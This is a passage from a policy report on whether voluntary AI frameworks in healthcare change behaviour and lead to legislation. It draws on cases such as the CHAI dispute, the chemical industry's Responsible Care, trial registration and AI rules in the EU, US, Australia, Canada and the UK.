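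The low cost of voluntary rules does not mean that poor countries rely on them most. CLIAS reports that 70% of the countries that have put resources into voluntary AI programmes are in Europe, Central or East Asia, or the Pacific. A poor country's health ministry can adopt WHO guidance for almost nothing, but somebody still has to adapt it to hospitals that keep records on paper, and then persuade those hospitals to use it.

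Much of the cost also moves from the government to the hospital. CHAI's Brian Anderson recalled talking with one of the best-resourced hospitals in the United States, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that the hospital couldn't afford to oversee many more. A small hospital couldn't match that spending. A badly designed statute would impose the same work on the hospital and add a fine for not doing it, as defenders of voluntary frameworks can point out. A better statute could provide money, or put the duty on the developer, who can spread the cost over all its customers.

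### Who complies, and who only joins

Marchant concedes that without a penalty the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not. The hospitals that comply are probably the ones that already test their tools, so a framework that reaches only them will improve their documentation but do little for patients elsewhere. Tournas and Bowman, in *AI Insurance* (2021), report that critics also complain that token compliance makes competition unfair, because companies that fully comply bear costs that companies with only a policy document avoid.

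Economists also worry that bad actors will join voluntary programs. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe two forms of this problem. In adverse selection, poor performers sign up to hide among good ones. In moral hazard, a member adopts the outward form of the standard but skips the effort, because nobody can see the difference. A hospital could form an AI committee, write a policy and train its staff but never compare an alert with patient records, and to outsiders it would look much like a hospital that had also checked its alerts.

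Marchant argues that voluntary frameworks can be enforced indirectly, when someone other than the government makes compliance a condition of something valuable. Insurers can require risk management before they offer cover, research funders can attach conditions to grants, and business partners can insist on certification. His best example is stem cell research. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he explains that scientists follow agreed standards because they need to publish, and the top journals publish only researchers who show that they complied.

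Insurers have a less encouraging record. Tournas and Bowman describe how large insurers studied the risks of nanotechnology in the 2000s, before governments had written specific rules. One company launched a policy for nanomaterial manufacturers in 2010 but seems to have since withdrawn it, perhaps because nobody was making significant claims. Hospital AI has also produced few claims so far.

Another objection is that voluntary rules delay binding ones. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) observes that many organisations with their own AI principles have used them to argue against regulation. Marchant sees the same behaviour more kindly, as companies following guidelines to keep the government from writing stricter rules. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the same research programme, gives the example of video game publishers, who created age ratings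 to avoid government interference. Both accounts can be right, but the second depends on a believable threat of regulation, because a company has less reason to behave well if it thinks no law is coming.

### The dispute over CHAI

Large organisations have most of the expertise needed to write a framework, so they may write the rules to suit themselves. Jim O'Neill and Marty Makary, then US deputy health secretary and head of the FDA, accused CHAI of this in October 2025 in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They wrote that technology companies and big hospital systems had built CHAI, "perhaps looking to undercut their new competitors", and that the Biden administration had given it power to regulate and stifle startups. Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* reports that Health Secretary Robert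 F. Kennedy Jr. praised the article and warned of a "regulatory cartel".

The accusation goes back to a plan for about 30 assurance labs that would have tested AI tools before hospitals bought them. CHAI's leaders proposed the network in late 2023, and Biden administration officials promoted it. Two of those officials sat on CHAI's board without a vote until July 2024. Major hospital systems and companies such as Microsoft backed CHAI at the time, and some of the labs might have been at academic medical centres. A startup could therefore have ended up sending its product to a rival, or a rival's partner, for approval. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* quotes O'Neill's objection, made to Politico, that nobody should feel compelled to submit work "for the analysis of their competitors".

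Anderson replied that CHAI's 3,000 members include startups and smaller healthcare providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won't Squeeze Out The Startups* (2025). He later told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI was not a quasi-regulator or a gatekeeper, and that it had engaged with the government because officials asked it to.

The officials exaggerated CHAI's power. CHAI had no legal authority over any company, as O'Neill himself emphasised in *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* (Becker's Hospital Review). By Anderson's account, it had also abandoned the labs near the start of 2025, months before the attack. The opinion article doesn't name any startup that CHAI kept out of the market.

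But CHAI did have a conflict of interest. Founding health systems, including Duke and the Mayo Clinic, pledged it $1.25 million, and one startup said that some startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. With those ties, CHAI would have had trouble convincing anyone that it could fail a member's product. CHAI's critics have interests too. The investment firm a16z, one of the loudest, backs healthcare startups.

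CHAI's guidance for hospitals is less open to this charge than the labs were, because it covers how hospitals manage their tools, not which products may be sold. Large vendors could still benefit if hospitals start demanding paperwork that a five-person company can't produce. Lobbyists also influence statutes, as the fight over medical devices in the EU shows. But legislators have to publish a draft and vote on it in public, whereas CHAI said nothing about the end of the labs until June 2025.

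Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the attack, though Anderson says no healthcare providers did. O'Neill was milder later in Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI*, where he accepted that companies may work together as long as nobody mistakes CHAI for the regulator. Small hospitals probably lost the most, since they can't afford to run full tests themselves and a network of labs might have run them instead. The American Heart Association is working on a smaller lab for predictive tools in heart disease.

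### How many frameworks have any means of enforcement?

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant collected 634 voluntary AI programmes from around the world, published between 2001 and 2019. According to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, about 30% of them (roughly 190) publicly mentioned a way to enforce or implement their contents, while the other 440 or so did not.

Even 30% is generous, because a programme could qualify without checks by an independent third party. Describing staff training, an internal committee or a person assigned to promote the cause was enough. Only 16 of the 634 were certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes, while 344 were recommendations or strategies and 158 were sets of principles.

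The collection is limited as evidence about hospitals because it covers every sector, ends three years before ChatGPT appeared, and records what the documents contain, not what anyone did afterwards. A programme with no stated mechanism might still work if its readers want to follow it. But the count suggests that most voluntary frameworks were written with no plan to check whether they worked.

Who issues a recommendation matters as much as its wording. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and sorted recommendations by whether the issuing body had enforcement powers. Only 32 recommendations came from a body with such powers, about 8% of all the provisions found. Hospitals read "should" differently when it comes from a body that also inspects them. The health authorities in Dubai and Abu Dhabi have this advantage over WHO because they license hospitals.

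### What AI companies did with their promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect their models from theft and report what the models can and can't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they kept them.

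The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored every company on each, which gave 480 scores. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 76% of the scores. They settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. The gap was even larger between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, which averaged 74%, and the other ten companies, which averaged 41%.

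Results also varied a lot between promises:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report uses the model is not suitable for | 15 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Give safety teams real resources or authority | 2 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

All the companies described what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Few showed that they had taken measures that cost money or let outsiders see how they operate. Eleven published nothing that counted towards their promise to protect their models from theft.

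The scores may be too low, because a company can keep a promise without publishing proof, and it often has good reason to keep security details secret. The scores are also not evidence that the promises changed anything, because Wang and colleagues did not measure what the companies were doing before they signed. They suspect that the first group scored higher because its business already fitted the commitments. They also found some commitments too vague to judge, such as the one to protect children. Hospital frameworks are similarly vague when they recommend telling patients about AI "when appropriate".

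Companies that sell medical AI have been no more open. Jana Fehr and colleagues reported in 2024 that the public documents for AI radiology products with CE marking lacked most of the information they looked for, including much about training data and about which patients and settings a product might not suit. These products had all passed a legal check. Device law required their makers to show evidence to an assessor, but largely let them decide how much to tell the public.

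### What happened in the chemical industry

The best-known test of a voluntary scheme without penalties is Responsible Care, a programme the US chemical industry's main trade association introduced in 1989. The association was responding to a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, and to the industry's worsening reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

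All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt the programme, which had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. These practices covered what companies had to organise, without specifying the results they had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but didn't specify their size. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices.

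Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive, which no outside party had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that ignored the programme, but at the time of the study it had never done so.

There were reasons to think this might work anyway. Executives met regularly, so a company that lagged behind could expect some embarrassment. New habits might spread through the industry, and members could copy each other's best methods. Hospital frameworks depend on much the same hopes.

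Chemical companies that joined the voluntary program reduced their pollution, but more slowly than the industry as a whole. Michael Lenox explained in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the comparison covered 1,500 chemical companies and accounted for plant size and product type. King and Lenox concluded that it is hard for an industry to keep self-regulation effective without explicit sanctions. Because the companies chose whether to join, the result doesn't prove that membership slowed their pollution cuts. Companies that expected to improve slowly may have been more eager for the recognition that came with membership.

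The nuclear power industry had a stricter scheme. Its association used outside checks, and members knew that a bad report could close a plant. On two occasions the association passed its own findings to the government regulator, which then inspected and in one case ordered a shutdown.

The Joint Commission and CHAI frameworks for hospitals share a weakness with Responsible Care. They describe committees, policies and regular tests, but let each hospital decide what result is good enough. The new certificate involves an outside review, which is an improvement on a signed letter from the chief executive.

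Hospitals have a stronger reason than chemical plants to take a voluntary framework seriously. Pollution mostly harms the neighbours, while a bad sepsis alert harms the hospital's own patients, whom its staff want to save and who can sue. But US factories had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could identify the members that were falling behind. No hospital has to publish how many sepsis cases its alert missed. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which gives each company a reason to let others do the work. This temptation is probably weaker among hospitals, because patients tend to distinguish between them.

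### Does accreditation make hospitals better?

Hospital accreditation is a closer comparison, although it carries more force than an AI framework. PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* summarises a 2018 *BMJ* study by Lam and colleagues, who used Medicare data to compare 3,337 accredited hospitals, 2,847 of them accredited by the Joint Commission, with 1,063 that state inspectors reviewed instead. The data covered about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over admitted for one of 15 common medical conditions or six types of surgery.

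| Result | Accredited hospitals | State-reviewed hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |

The difference in death rates for medical conditions that Healthcare Dive reported, four deaths per 1,000 patients, was not statistically significant. The difference in readmissions that Crist reported was significant but small. Patients rated the state-reviewed hospitals slightly higher, and hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

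This study compared hospitals checked by private inspectors with hospitals checked by public ones, and both groups risked their Medicare income if they failed. It suggests that private inspectors did about as well as public ones. People sometimes cite it as proof that accreditation is useless, but it didn't include unchecked hospitals for comparison. If the result also holds for AI, a government could leave the inspections to accreditors, provided that hospitals still face a penalty for failing.

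Pellegrini (2019), a surgeon, answered the study with a count of the wider research. Of 170 articles with a statistical analysis, 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four were negative. A more selective review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, looked at studies of patients' outcomes and found 15 with a benefit, five without one and none with overall harm. Much of this work compares hospitals that meet more standards with hospitals that meet fewer. Well-run hospitals are likely to meet more standards and have fewer deaths even without accreditation, so counting such studies doesn't settle whether accreditation improves care.

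*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* gets around this problem by comparing hospitals with themselves. Joint Commission inspectors arrive without warning, so the patients admitted that week should be much like those admitted in the weeks before and after. At 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, patients admitted during inspection weeks were slightly less likely to die, especially at major teaching hospitals. The hospitals had the same certificate and standards in all of those weeks, but during inspections they were being watched. The benefit seems to have faded after the inspectors left.

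### When voluntary schemes change behaviour

The schemes that worked had at least one source of pressure that the others lacked. Stem cell researchers needed journals to publish their work. Nuclear operators faced outside checks and a regulator that could act on the results. Game publishers expected a law if they did nothing. Pressure also works better when a standard is precise enough for outsiders to tell whether an organisation has met it. The chemical industry's pollution code and several White House commitments were too imprecise for that. Organisations also keep promises that recover their costs, with or without a scheme.

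By these tests, the four kinds of regulatory gap are not equally suited to voluntary rules.

| Gap | Who could apply pressure? | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule covers the product but not its use | Accreditors, insurers, those who pay for care | Yes, from test results and patient records |
| A rule exists but does not yet apply, or nobody enforces it | Buyers through contracts; the coming law itself | Yes, from documents |
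| No rule exists, as with general chatbots | The hospital, for tools it supplies; licensing boards | Only for tools the hospital knows about |
| Two rules conflict | Only a legislature or a court | Not applicable |

Local validation is the practice best suited to enforcement, because an inspector can check whether a hospital compared its sepsis alert with confirmed cases by asking for the numbers. But neither the Joint Commission nor Medicare has so far made local validation of AI a condition of accreditation or payment. That leaves the guidance roughly where the chemical industry's Responsible Care program was, with good practices but no sanctions to enforce them.

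Voluntary frameworks also work better alongside a law with a firm date. A European hospital that knows it will need trained overseers in August 2028 has a reason to appoint them early, and voluntary guidance can show it how. That reason weakens each time the EU postpones the date. Where a regulator doesn't enforce its own rule, as with many US sepsis alerts, hospitals can refuse to buy tools that the FDA hasn't reviewed, but this works only if enough of them refuse for vendors to care.

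Chatbot use is harder to oversee because a hospital can check the logs of a chatbot it supplies, but not of one on a doctor's own phone. Pressure on doctors who use their own chatbots would have to come from licensing boards, which usually hear about a case only after a patient has complained.

Voluntary guidance helps least when laws conflict, because no voluntary body can exempt a hospital from a statute. It can help when laws only overlap. For example, the EU advises keeping one set of documents for both medical device law and the AI Act.

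## Do voluntary frameworks lead to legislation?

Some voluntary frameworks become law, but usually only when a legislature already wants to act and has a bill that is likely to pass. Others are widely adopted without becoming law, or the law meant to follow them is never passed. Nobody appears to have measured how often each outcome occurs, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

### Clinical trial registration

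The best-documented example in medicine is the registration of clinical trials. Drug companies used to publish trials that favoured their products and leave others unpublished, so doctors saw a misleading selection. If researchers register every trial before they know its result, other people can notice when a result is never published.

The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in February 2000 and was mostly voluntary. A 1997 statute required companies to register trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases, but it set no specific penalty, and many companies ignored it.

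In September 2004, the editors of a group of leading journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would publish only registered trials. This applied to trials that began recruiting from July 2005, and researchers had until 13 September to register trials already under way. Deborah Zarin, who directed the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and two colleagues counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73%. Of the 2,670 entries that companies added in those months, only 76% gave the trial's main outcome measure, and some of these descriptions were vague.

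Congress passed a much stronger law in September 2007. It made registration compulsory for most drug and device trials after the earliest phase and required researchers to post results, generally within a year of collecting the main data. It also allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day. Robert Califf and colleagues found that researchers registered 28,881 trials of treatments and other interventions in the three years before the law and 40,970 in the three years after, an increase of 42%.

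Compliance with the duty to post results was poor. Monique Anderson and colleagues examined 13,327 trials that probably fell under the law and had ended by August 2012, and found that 13.4% had posted results within a year. In 2020, after the government had issued detailed regulations, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that 40.9% of trials had posted results on time and 63.8% had posted them at all, but the FDA had still fined nobody.

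The journals help explain the difference. A researcher who wants to publish has to satisfy an editor, who can check a registration number in a minute. A company with a failed drug may not want to publish, so editors can't pressure it to comply. For years, no regulator was willing to impose the fines needed to enforce the law.

The registry may not have caused the 2007 law. In June 2004, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for allegedly hiding trials in which its antidepressant had not helped children. That scandal pressured both the editors and Congress. The registry did make legislation easier, because Congress could expand a working database instead of designing a new one.

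### The EU's ethics guidelines

In April 2019, a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The group also wrote a checklist, which more than 350 organisations tested.

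The test gave the Commission findings it could use in a law. In February 2020 the Commission reported that existing law already covered several of the requirements, but that many sectors had no specific rules on transparency, traceability or human oversight. In April 2021 it proposed the AI Act, which included duties on all three. For hospitals, these became requirements that high-risk tools come with instructions and keep automatic logs, and that trained people oversee their use.

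The Act, in force since August 2024, refers in its preamble to the seven requirements and leaves social and environmental well-being largely to voluntary codes. But it is stricter than the guidelines in at least one respect, because it bans social scoring. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, complained in 2019 that the group had removed its "red lines", or uses of AI that should never be allowed. One of these was scoring citizens on their behaviour.

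The EU would probably have legislated even without the guidelines. Ursula von der Leyen promised an AI law in July 2019, as a candidate for Commission president, only three months after they came out. The guidelines therefore seem to have influenced the law's content more than the decision to legislate. The process was also slow, as hospitals' duties for AI in medical devices will start more than nine years after the guidelines appeared.

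### Planned changes to AI devices

The FDA's rules on updates to AI devices began as an idea in an April 2019 discussion paper. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a significant change to a device, which is awkward for software that improves when its maker retrains it on new data. The FDA suggested that a company could describe in advance the changes it planned and how it would test them. If the agency accepted the plan, the company could make those changes without applying again.

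Suppose a company wants to retrain its sepsis alert every year. Its plan could require each new version to catch at least 80% of cases in a fixed set of test records before any hospital receives it. Under the plan, the company could not release a version that caught 78%.

According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA accepted its first plans as early as 2020 and published an action plan on AI in 2021. Congress gave its authorisation only in December 2022, and the FDA completed its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The guidance kept the two parts of the 2019 idea, the list of changes and the method for testing them, and added an assessment of the plan's risks and benefits.

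This is the closest match between an early proposal and a later law, but it was also the easiest case. The agency that proposed the plans already decided which devices could go on sale, so it could test them on real applications. Manufacturers also had a strong reason to support the law, because it saves them work. A rule that required hospitals to pay for local validation would have less support.

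Covington, a law firm that advises device companies, thinks the FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI could lead to formal policy in months or years, as an earlier discussion paper did. The FDA took five years and eight months to get from that earlier paper to final guidance. At that pace, final guidance on generative AI would come in April 2032.

One idea in the 2026 paper could matter sooner. Companies that build general-purpose models could voluntarily file information about them with the FDA, and device makers could, with permission, cite the file in their own applications. If the FDA came to rely on these files, a model company that refused to file might lose healthcare customers even though no law required it to.

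### Principles that spread without becoming law

In October 2021, the US, Canadian and UK device regulators published ten principles for developing medical devices that use machine learning. The principles include keeping training data separate from test data, judging how well clinicians and the software perform together, and monitoring the software once it is in use. In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum adopted ten principles based on them.

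The principles have spread to many more countries but are still not binding. They are relevant to a company seeking approval because the regulators that endorsed them also review its application and can ask how it separated its data.

Schwab and colleagues cite the view that international coordination on AI is most likely to come through "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments become common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. The machine-learning principles fit this description.

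### Australia and Canada

Australia had the most explicit plan to turn voluntary rules into binding ones. In September 2024, the government published a voluntary AI safety standard with ten guardrails and, on the same day, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The first nine in each set were almost identical. The tenth voluntary guardrail was to consult the people affected by an organisation's AI, while the tenth mandatory one would have required organisations to prove compliance through a conformity assessment. A company that followed the voluntary standard would have been nearly ready for the mandatory rules.

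Australia's proposed mandatory guardrails for AI never became law. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing them until reviews had found gaps in existing law. In October the government replaced its voluntary standard with updated guidance built around six practices, the "AI6", according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025) reports that the national AI plan, published on 2 December, relied on existing laws and stepped back from tougher rules for high-risk uses.

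Commentators disagree about whether Australia has dropped mandatory AI guardrails for good. Piper Alderman's *Australia now has a national AI plan* says the government has officially abandoned them. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, describes a pause that gave business what it wanted. Ed Husic, the minister who had promoted the guardrails, had left the post by then. Three legal academics, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), call the decision "a major reversal" in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*.

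The plan also uses a new AI Safety Institute to test AI systems and share information about their risks. Schwab and colleagues found that governments in their sample had set up almost every such evaluation body without the power to act on its findings.

In hospitals, the guardrails would have mattered most for tools that are not on Australia's device register. These could include administrative software or a general chatbot that a hospital gives its doctors.

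Canada introduced its AI and Data Act in parliament in June 2022, as part of a larger bill that would also have rewritten privacy law. In September 2023, while the bill was still under debate, the government published a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI, meant to apply until the law took effect. In January 2025 the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. That ended every unfinished government bill, including this one, but the voluntary code stayed in place.

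### The UK's sandbox and commission

The United Kingdom is still deciding how much of its voluntary work to put into law. Its device regulator, the MHRA, runs a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock, where it works with developers to see how well current rules work for real products.

The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 with four case studies, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). A second phase ended in March 2026 and included seven more case studies, covering voice tools, large language models, and diagnostic software for cancer and rare diseases. It also tested change plans like those the FDA accepts. Neither phase produced formal guidance, but the agency passed the findings to a new National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, according to MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025).

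The MHRA set up the commission in September 2025 as an independent advisory body without statutory powers. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73% of respondents to its research thought the current framework was insufficient to ensure safety and performance.

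One of the main proposals in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) is to introduce new AI models in hospitals under close supervision and grant them fuller authorisation only after they have performed well there. The commission also wants continuous monitoring of AI devices, a way for the public to look up safety problems with a particular device, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. HTN reports that these powers would include fines for manufacturers.

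Another proposal concerns medical software that gets no outside review. Many makers assign their own products to the lowest risk class, so the regulator knows little about the risks. The commission thinks some of these products need more than self-registration before hospitals use them.

Hospitals would mostly get help and clearer contracts. The health department would develop a toolkit for judging whether a hospital is ready to use a particular AI product. Hospitals that shared their methods would get access to what others had learned. Purchase contracts would set out what the manufacturer and the hospital must each do to control risk, so that front-line staff don't bear all the responsibility. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

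The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives dates for the first steps:

- draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026;
- a full timetable by spring 2027;
- a consultation during 2027 on which software counts as a device and which risk class it belongs in.

A third phase of the sandbox, with three years of funding, will test how to monitor AI devices after hospitals start using them.

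None of these dated steps is a new law, but a 2021 Act lets ministers change device rules by regulation, which is much quicker than passing a new statute. Ministers have already used this power to impose stricter duties on manufacturers to monitor devices after sale. Those duties have been in force in Great Britain since June 2025.

The sandbox's influence is harder to judge than this sequence suggests. The commission recommended change plans, which the sandbox had tested, but the FDA had already accepted such plans for six years. The MHRA ran the sandbox, set up the commission and would gain the new powers, so its statements that the sandbox informed the commission are not independent evidence. A sandbox also doesn't guarantee a law. Singapore has run an AI sandbox since 2019 and has no binding AI law, according to AuntMinnieEurope.

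### Why some frameworks became law

Three conditions might explain the different results: somebody who can insist on compliance, evidence from people who have used the framework, and a practical way to pass a law.

| Case | Who could insist on it? | Evidence from use | Route to a law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Journal editors | Thousands of public entries | FDA funding bill | US statute, 2007 |
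| EU ethics guidelines | Nobody | Test by more than 350 organisations | Commission proposal | AI Act, 2024 |
| FDA change plans | FDA | Real applications from 2020 | Government spending bill | US statute, 2022 |
| Machine-learning principles | Regulators, informally | Little published | None planned | International principles, 2025 |
| Australian standard | Nobody | Little published | Proposal, but no bill | Dropped, 2025 |
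| Canadian code | Nobody | Little published | Bill before parliament | Bill died, 2025 |
| UK sandbox | MHRA | Eleven case studies | Existing power to make regulations | Undecided |

A framework can become law without being enforced first, as the EU guidelines did. Regulators can also keep a framework voluntary even though they could probably require it, as with the machine-learning principles. Enforcement before legislation seems to add experience with compliance. Journal editors and the FDA had shown that researchers and companies could meet the requirement, which is useful to a legislature that worries about asking for the impossible.

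Evidence from use mainly affected what the laws contained. The EU's test showed which requirements existing law had missed, and the trial registry gave Congress a list of data fields. No similar evidence exists for most hospital AI frameworks. The Joint Commission could provide it by publishing its findings from certifying hospitals, such as how many test a sepsis alert on their own patients and what those tests show.

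Whether a proposal became law depended most on the bill that carried it. Both American laws were part of bills that Congress badly needed to pass. The 2007 bill renewed the fees that help pay for the FDA's reviews, and the 2022 bill funded the whole government. Canada's proposed AI law was tied to a disputed privacy reform and failed with it. Chance also played a part, because the voluntary code might now be an example of a framework that led to law if Canada's parliament had sat for a few more months.

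Seven cases can't prove any of this, especially since all are well known. Hundreds of other voluntary AI programmes have led to no law, and researchers rarely study them. A fair test would be to list every framework from one year, such as 2019, and count how many had influenced a statute ten years later.

### Does guidance delay law?

Some critics argue that voluntary guidance makes binding law less likely, because a government can point to it as proof that it has acted. The best evidence for this view comes from the UK. According to DHSC's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the government set out proposed legal changes for software and AI in June 2022, and the MHRA has been releasing guidance alongside them. The consultation on how to classify AI devices will begin in 2027, about five years after those proposals. HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations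 on the regulation of AI* (2025) reported that the government also accepted 15 recommendations from another advisory body on AI devices. A government can accept advice and issue guidance for years while the low-risk class still contains software that nobody outside the company has checked.

However, the guidance may not have caused the delay. After leaving the EU, the UK had to rewrite its whole system of device law, and it changed governments in 2024. The new post-market duties, which apply to devices in general, also took three years to arrive. Rules for AI may have been slow for the same reasons.

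Australia only partly fits the critics' argument. Its government dropped the binding guardrails and kept voluntary guidance, but the reason it gave was that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, according to the plan quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. It could have given the same reason if the voluntary standard had never existed. The standard may even have helped the case for a law by showing businesses what they would have to do under it.

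The EU's guidelines and the editors' rule on trials both came before binding laws, so guidance does not always prevent legislation. The guidance could still have delayed these laws. Researchers have no good comparison for the EU or the US Congress that would show when the laws would have passed without it.

Whether a voluntary framework leads to legislation probably depends on whether the government sets a deadline. Canada's code was supposed to be temporary, but it had no expiry date, so nothing forced the government to replace it when the bill died. A voluntary framework could expire on a fixed date unless the government renews it or proposes a law, and hospitals could be required to report what happened while they used it. Governments can also return from law to voluntary practice, as the US did when it ended its model card rule.
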